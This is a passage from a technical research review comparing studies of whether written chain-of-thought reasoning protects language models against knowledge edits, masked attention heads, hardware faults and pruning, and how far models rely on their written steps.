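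CaKE trains all layers on small tasks that make the model use the new fact. For example, if an edit makes a person a citizen of Japan, the model might read that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and have to answer which page mentions the person's country. After this training, Llama 3 8B answered 57.3% of MQuAKE's invented-change questions correctly, compared with 17.6% after ROME. On the individual facts, it scored 90.6% after CaKE and 86.8% after ROME, so the improvement came mostly from combining facts. Yao and colleagues do not show whether written steps would have closed the same gap.

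### Facts that models learn separately

The order of layers cannot be the whole explanation. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about married couples. For example, a model might be trained on the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

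The training data contained 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, it also included the combined question, answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, it included only the individual facts, so the models had to put the facts together to answer the combined question correctly.

The models learned the individual facts and answered the new combined questions well when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. Llama and Qwen2.5 7B also showed no sign of partial success, since they assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

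Balesni and colleagues then tried to make Llama store the facts in a usable order across its layers. They trained roughly the first 12 layers on the marriages and the next 12 on the birthplaces, before training the whole model on combined questions. If facts were normally spread randomly over the layers, about half would already be in a usable order, so the direct score would be around 50% if order were the only problem. The score stayed close to chance even after this training.

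Another experiment rewarded the model during training for representing the spouse's name at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its direct accuracy on the new questions did not improve.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents "Hay" differently when it is an answer than when it is the subject of another question. Training on the marriage teaches the model to produce the name, while training on the birthplace teaches it to respond to the name in a text. Writing "Hay" turns the output of one step into an input for the next. This would explain why written steps help even when all the facts are in suitable layers, but Balesni and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

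Llama directly answered some combined questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, and sometimes when only one fact was new. In 17 datasets, it learned new facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then had to name the language's creator or release year. Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the existing ones. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly, but its direct score was roughly 20%.

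MQuAKE questions often combine an edited fact with facts from the original training, so they resemble these mixed questions more than the fully invented ones. But the mixed experiment tested new facts only in the first hop, so it doesn't show whether they would work as well in the second, where early-layer edits usually fail.

### Splitting questions into written sub-questions

Other methods leave the old fact in the weights and supply the new one as text. Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, stores the edits in a separate list. The model works through one sub-question at a time. It writes the sub-question and a tentative answer, looks up the most similar edit, and replaces its answer if the edit contradicts it.

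With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the questions based on invented changes, while MEMIT with written steps answered 11.8%. GPT-3.5 reached 52.1%, but its score fell to 30.9% when the list contained the edits for all 3,000 questions. The share of questions for which the search found every necessary edit fell from 88.1% to 59.7%.

A model can also miss an edit by dividing the question in the wrong place, which Liu and colleagues call edit skipping. In their example, an edit changes the president of the United States, and the model is then asked where the First Lady was born. If it uses the sub-question "Who is the First Lady?", it may answer from memory without looking up the president. Their method, IRAKE, searches the edits before it divides the question and uses any relevant ones as a guide. With all edits in the list, Llama 3 8B scored 55.2% with IRAKE and 14.3% with MeLLo.

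More hops and irrelevant facts also cause failures. In *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested MeLLo with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. MeLLo's accuracy fell from 80.9% on two-hop questions to 9.3% on four-hop ones. EditCoT, another method based on written reasoning, scored 67.5% on four-hop questions when the prompt contained only relevant facts, but 30.1% when it included four irrelevant facts for each relevant one.

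Their own method, Reason-KE, supplies the new facts in the prompt and trains Qwen2.5-7B to write out which ones matter before it answers. They also trained a version on final answers alone:

| | Relevant facts only | Two distractors per fact | Four distractors per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to write reasoning | 93.8% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| Trained to answer at once | 92.0% | 50.6% | 38.4% |

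Written reasoning added less than 2 points when the prompt contained only relevant facts, but 49 points when it also contained four distractors. The written steps therefore helped the model mainly to select the right facts rather than to combine them. This test disturbed the prompt rather than the model's weights.

Overlap between training and test questions could also have raised the scores of both trained versions. Reason-KE's training data came from the full set of 9,218 questions with invented changes, and its test used the 3,000-question version. The paper says the two sets do not overlap, but Zhong and colleagues describe the smaller set as a sample from the larger one.

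## Why studies reach different answers

Published results disagree partly because few researchers made the same comparison. In the table, "unknown" means researchers tested both ways of answering but did not publish the scores needed for that measure.

| Study | Intervention | Duration | Task | Ways of answering | Absolute protection | Relative protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Computational faults | Transient | GSM8K | Both | Unknown | Positive |
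| Sun and colleagues | Memory faults | Persistent | GSM8K | Both | Unknown | Positive |
| Merullo and colleagues | Curvature edit | Persistent | GSM8K | Written only | Untested | Untested |
| Li and colleagues | 4-bit weights | Persistent | GSM8K, MATH | Written only | Untested | Untested |
| Gromov and colleagues | Layer removal | Persistent | MMLU | Both | No clear sign | No clear sign |
| Gromov and colleagues | Layer removal | Persistent | GSM8K | Written only | Untested | Untested |
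| Shrestha and colleagues | Layer removal | Persistent | GSM8K | Written only | Untested | Untested |
| Wu and colleagues | Retrieval heads masked | Persistent | GSM8K, MuSiQue, MMLU | Both | Negative | Negative |
| Gema and colleagues | Retrieval heads masked | Persistent | MuSiQue, open-book | Both | Negative | Negative |
| Gema and colleagues | Retrieval heads masked | Persistent | MuSiQue, closed-book | Both | Near zero up to 50 heads, then negative | Mixed up to 50 heads, then negative |
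| Li and colleagues | Retrieval heads masked | Persistent | Reasoning about images | Both | Negative | Unknown |
| Dura and colleagues | Heads chosen from written solutions | Persistent | SVAMP word problems | Both | Negative | Negative |
| Zhong and colleagues | Knowledge edits (MEND, ROME, MEMIT) | Persistent | MQuAKE | Both | Mixed | Positive |

Wu and colleagues give their scores only in a chart, so the signs in that row are based on their statement that masking hardly affected direct answers but significantly affected answers with written reasoning.

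The positive results come from hardware faults and knowledge edits, and the clearest negative ones from switching off attention heads.

### Arithmetic and factual chains

Written steps divide a word problem into easier sums, but the model still has to calculate each one. When a factual question is divided into lookups, the model may still be able to recall each fact even if it can't combine them in a single pass. If this difference matters, written steps should protect factual questions better than arithmetic whenever an intervention doesn't damage the recall of single facts.

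Some results fit this explanation. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts when asked about them individually, and writing out steps raised its multi-hop accuracy from 7.4% to 19.9%. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts could combine those facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they answered directly. In the sheep problem, the edited model wrote down the right numbers to add but got the total wrong.

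Other results don't fit. The curvature edit also damaged closed-book recall, so lookups don't always stay intact. Masking retrieval heads harmed answers to factual questions far more when the model wrote out steps than when it answered directly. Under hardware faults, the model kept a larger share of its GSM8K accuracy when it wrote out steps, even though it still had to calculate. With 4-bit weights, the larger Llama models kept slightly more of their accuracy on GSM8K than on MMLU.

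These exceptions are consistent with a narrower version of the idea, that written steps help if the operation each step relies on still works. That operation is calculation in a word problem, recall in a closed-book question, and searching the prompt in an open-book question.

A proper comparison of arithmetic and factual questions requires testing the same model with the same intervention on both. Among the studies in the table, only Wu and colleagues did this both with and without chain-of-thought. Masking retrieval heads in Mistral-7B had the same effect on GSM8K (arithmetic) as on MuSiQue (factual questions), which gives no sign of a difference between the two. However, they don't state whether the model was given the MuSiQue paragraphs, so it's unclear whether it searched for facts in the prompt or recalled them from training.

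Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment with nearly the same design in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They had five models answer questions both directly and after writing a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at the answer position into features, removed the features that both kinds of answer shared, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They report similarly large drops with and without a chain of thought.

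They also removed the same number of the most active features, which had only a slightly larger effect. The table averages those drops over the five models:

| Fall in the answer's probability | Direct answer | After written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.68 | 0.64 |

On GSM8K, every model lost more probability with written steps than without them. On the other three tests, none of which requires chaining facts as MuSiQue does, the two averages were close. The result therefore depended on the task, since the models and procedure were the same. But the intervention came after the models had finished their chains, so the experiment covers only the last stage, in which a model reads off its answer.

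Differences in task difficulty could also look like a difference between arithmetic and factual questions. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one written reasoning step, deleted everything after it and let three models continue. They did this on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, changing only the text and not the models themselves. The models ignored the error on tasks that were easy for them and carried it forward on hard ones.

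Written reasoning can also help a lot with factual questions that require combining several facts. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), switching on thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA, a test of single facts, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, a multi-hop test. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gains were 9.8% and 15.9%. A model can lose more accuracy from a damaged chain on tasks where reasoning helps more, whether they involve numbers or facts.

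### Explanations tested with all four scores

Researchers have tested some explanations for the disagreement much more directly than others. The choice of measure is the best supported, because checking it requires only arithmetic on published scores. For example, after MEMIT edits based on real changes, GPT-J's absolute protection was −8.0 points, but its relative protection was +9.4.

Different measures might also explain why the hardware-fault results seem to disagree with those from masking attention heads in a model that reads images. Sun and colleagues reported the share of accuracy retained after hardware faults, whereas the image study reported the percentage points lost. In both experiments, the model could have lost more points with chain-of-thought prompting than without it, yet retained a larger share of its accuracy. But in the open-book MuSiQue test, chain-of-thought prompting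 did worse on both measures, so the choice of measure can't explain that test's conflict with the hardware result.

The evidence on the location of the facts is almost as direct, because Gema and colleagues asked the same model the same questions with and without the paragraphs containing them. With 50 heads masked, absolute protection was −10.3 points when the facts were in the prompt and −0.3 when they had to come from the weights. The second figure is less informative because the direct score was only 7.4% before masking.

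Whether the model had to find facts in its prompt or recall them from training could explain why direct answers hardly changed in Wu and colleagues' experiment but lost 12 points in Gema and colleagues' open-book test. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, whose contents Mistral could not have learned in training. When Mistral had the articles in its prompt, masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, by up to 23.1%. Mistral therefore needed these heads to find answers in a text. If Wu and colleagues ran MuSiQue without the paragraphs, Mistral had to answer from memory, so its stable direct accuracy is unsurprising.

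A third explanation is that interventions damage different abilities. For multi-hop questions, absolute protection was +13.5 points after ROME edits in GPT-J and −10.3 points after masking 50 retrieval heads in Llama 3 8B. ROME does not change the attention heads, so the edited model can still read an intermediate result it has written. Masking retrieval heads impairs the model's ability to find information in the text. The two figures also measure different things, since accuracy after an edit measures whether the model uses the new fact.

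Gema and colleagues tested part of this explanation by masking 50 random heads instead, and most of the effect disappeared. Nobody has damaged calculation, recall and retrieval in turn in a single model and tested it each time with and without chain-of-thought prompting.

How researchers choose components also affects the results, although the evidence comes from only 32 problems. In the SVAMP experiment, relative protection was −40 points for heads chosen from written solutions but slightly positive for random heads. Searching for heads while a model writes out its steps tends to find the ones that matter for that task. For a fair comparison, researchers would select one set of heads from written solutions and another from direct answers, then test both sets in both conditions.

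*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) has the opposite imbalance. The researchers found no additional reasoning heads in Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, so they zeroed 5 to 10 heads only with thinking switched off. Four of five scores rose, including AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 36.6%, a gain of about two problems. The score on AMC, another mathematics competition, fell from 67.4% to 61.4%. Without the same ablation in thinking mode, the effects in the two modes can't be compared.

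Selection is a less convincing explanation for the retrieval-head results, because the needle test finds those heads without written reasoning. Wu and colleagues also found that the heads' scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with their scores in its further-trained versions, so the selection depends little on whether a model has had chat training.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate. When Gema and colleagues shifted the output of selected heads, absolute protection on open-book MuSiQue was −18.5 points in the 8B model and +0.4 points in the 70B model, but the relative strength of the shift may also have differed between the two models.

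Two studies of models trained for long reasoning appear to conflict, and neither included a direct-answer condition. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recovered from a wrong step. Yuan and nine co-authors (2025) found that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can lead to entirely different chains and change accuracy, especially in reasoning models. Both findings can be true. Von Recum and colleagues used problems that every model had already solved, so a model could probably take a different route and still reach the right answer. On a problem the model can barely solve, a different chain is more likely to lead to a different answer.

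It is also difficult to get a direct answer from a reasoning model. In *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model scored 85.7% on GSM8K with thinking on and 72.7% with it off. The second score is far above the 8% to 35% that four other models achieved when they answered directly. But the model still wrote an average of 261 tokens with thinking off, compared with 2,455 with it on. On AIME 2025, it wrote more than 6,600 tokens with thinking off. A study that used this setting as its direct-answer condition would compare short written reasoning with long written reasoning.

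*Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines this problem in six models with explicit thinking controls, using GSM8K and MATH. Of 600 outputs, 402 contained text before the answer, and five annotators read all 402 to judge whether that text contained reasoning. Studies that measure protection would need the same check, repeated on the damaged model, because an intervention could change how often the model obeys the instruction.

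### Explanations with weaker tests

Low direct scores on GSM8K could explain why masking heads seemed to harm only chain-of-thought answers there, while hardware faults harmed direct answers more. Shan and colleagues had the same problem in follow-up tests on two tasks. Direct accuracy started at 13% to 29%, which they note left little room for further decline.

The feature-removal experiment supports the same conclusion. In Qwen3-8B, removing features lowered the probability of a GSM8K answer by 0.74 when the model wrote out steps and by 0.19 when it answered directly. Direct answers lost a smaller share of their original probability only if that probability was more than about a quarter of the original probability after written steps. Wang and colleagues compared cases where both methods gave the same prediction, but a model can give the same answer with much less confidence when it answers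 directly. Direct answers on the multiple-choice tests probably started with higher probabilities, which would explain why the gap almost disappeared there.

A floor effect can't explain every result, since direct accuracy on open-book MuSiQue started at 58.8%. Researchers could test its role in arithmetic by using easier problems, such as Kudo and colleagues' two-step problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8% of these directly and 99.5% with written steps, so both scores would have plenty of room to fall.

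Llama and Qwen solved almost no GSM8K problems after losing a quarter of their layers, although pruned models could still do some sums with one-token answers. Broken output could explain the difference, because a model that cannot finish writing a solution scores zero on that problem even if it can still do the arithmetic.

Fine-tuning, another kind of weight change, had this effect in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026). In one GSM8K result, a model scored 21.1% overall but 96.4% on a second measure, which appears to cover only outputs with valid reasoning. Those outputs made up 21.9% of the total, and 96.4% of 21.9% is 21.1%. Someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that fine-tuning had ruined the model's arithmetic. The 96.4% may overstate the model's ability, though, because the model may have finished its reasoning more often on easy problems.

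Broken output lowers scores mostly when the model writes out its reasoning, because a one-token answer is hard to leave unfinished. Protection can therefore look negative even when the model's reasoning is intact. Reporting the share of complete answers in all four conditions would reveal this, but no study in the table does so.

The duration of the intervention, and so the number of tokens it affects, has been tested least directly. It can't fully explain why the hardware and MuSiQue results differ. A computational fault acts once and a masked head stays off throughout, but memory faults also persist until the answer is complete, and relative protection was still positive for them.

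Researchers have varied how long an intervention lasts mainly in tests where the model writes out its steps. For example, Huang and colleagues compared early and late faults, but used written steps in every GSM8K test. The missing experiment would damage the same component for one token, for ten tokens and throughout the answer, with and without written steps. Both kinds of prompt should also contain the same number of worked examples, because Huang and colleagues propose adding examples to make models more resilient to faults.

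### When the test changes the mechanism

Interventions may also change whether a model relies on its chain of thought. In the Brown University study *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They had the model add two three-digit numbers because it might be able to solve such problems with or without written steps.

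For 111 + 435, the chain reads 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. Kang and colleagues made 256 problems by varying the numbers in this wording. They altered one number in the text and checked what the model wrote next. If the model relies on the written number, changing the second 511 to 611 should make it continue with 641 instead of 541. The model followed the change in only 21.1% of cases. The average across the five kinds of step they tested was 39.3%.

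The obvious conclusion is that the model mostly ignores its written steps. Kang and colleagues suspected instead that the altered number had made the model stop relying on that step. To find out, they recorded attention patterns, which determine how much weight each head gives to each earlier token, on 20 other addition problems. They then forced the model to use those patterns while it read the altered text:

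| Attention pattern | Model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Its own | 21.1% |
| From problems with no alteration | 73.3% |
| From problems with an altered number | 14.7% |

In the control (last row), forcing the model to use attention patterns from other problems does not by itself make it follow the altered number. Kang and colleagues infer that the model normally relies on the written number, but that an error in the text shifts its attention elsewhere.

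Interventions at individual layers support this. When the team replaced the number's activations at a single layer, the model mostly followed the change at layers 5 to 19 but kept the original result when the change came earlier or later. Early layers may detect the inconsistency and redirect attention before the middle layers use the number. The model also followed the change more often, in 56.6% of cases instead of 21.1%, when the team subtracted an activation direction that other researchers had linked to backtracking.

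The model may simply be checking whether two copies of a number agree. The chain contains 511 twice, as the result of one sum and the start of the next. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies, the model used the new number every time. When they changed only one copy of the final sum, the model always gave the user the original answer, but when they changed both, it gave the altered answer in 99.2% of cases.

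The effect was weaker for most other steps. For one step that copies the final sum, both sets of forced attention patterns made the model follow the alteration less often, so forcing attention patterns can itself impair the model. The experiments also covered only simple addition and had no direct-answer condition, so they don't measure whether chain-of-thought prompting protects against interventions.

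Accuracy after an intervention is a valid measure of what the damaged model can do, including any compensation. But a small loss of accuracy with written steps has two possible explanations, which affects how to interpret the four scores. The steps may have limited the effect of the damage, or the damage may have made the model stop using them and work out the answer internally. In the second case, the written-steps condition has partly become a direct-answer condition.

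When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an error, it reached the right answer in 58 of 60 hand-labelled cases. It openly corrected the mistake in 44, and in the other 14 it either added a step that brought the total back to the correct value or ignored its own wrong result. An accuracy score counts all 58 as successes, although only the 44 open corrections suggest that the written reasoning led to the answer.

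An intervention could also have the opposite effect. If it disabled heads that shift attention away from inconsistent numbers, the model would follow its own errors more often, and its accuracy with written steps would fall even if it calculated and copied as well as before. Researchers use activation patching to choose heads for ablation, but this method may make a head that reacts to mismatched inputs look important for ordinary reasoning.

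Researchers could add a separate test of reliance to the four accuracy scores. They would alter an intermediate number in the written solution and check whether the answer changes, first in the intact model and then in the damaged one. They would need to change every copy of the number, since changing only one can make reliance look much lower than it is. Deleting a step can also understate reliance, because the model may write the step again. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by generating the continuation repeatedly and preventing similar content from returning. Planning statements were especially likely to reappear, but had large effects when they were kept out.
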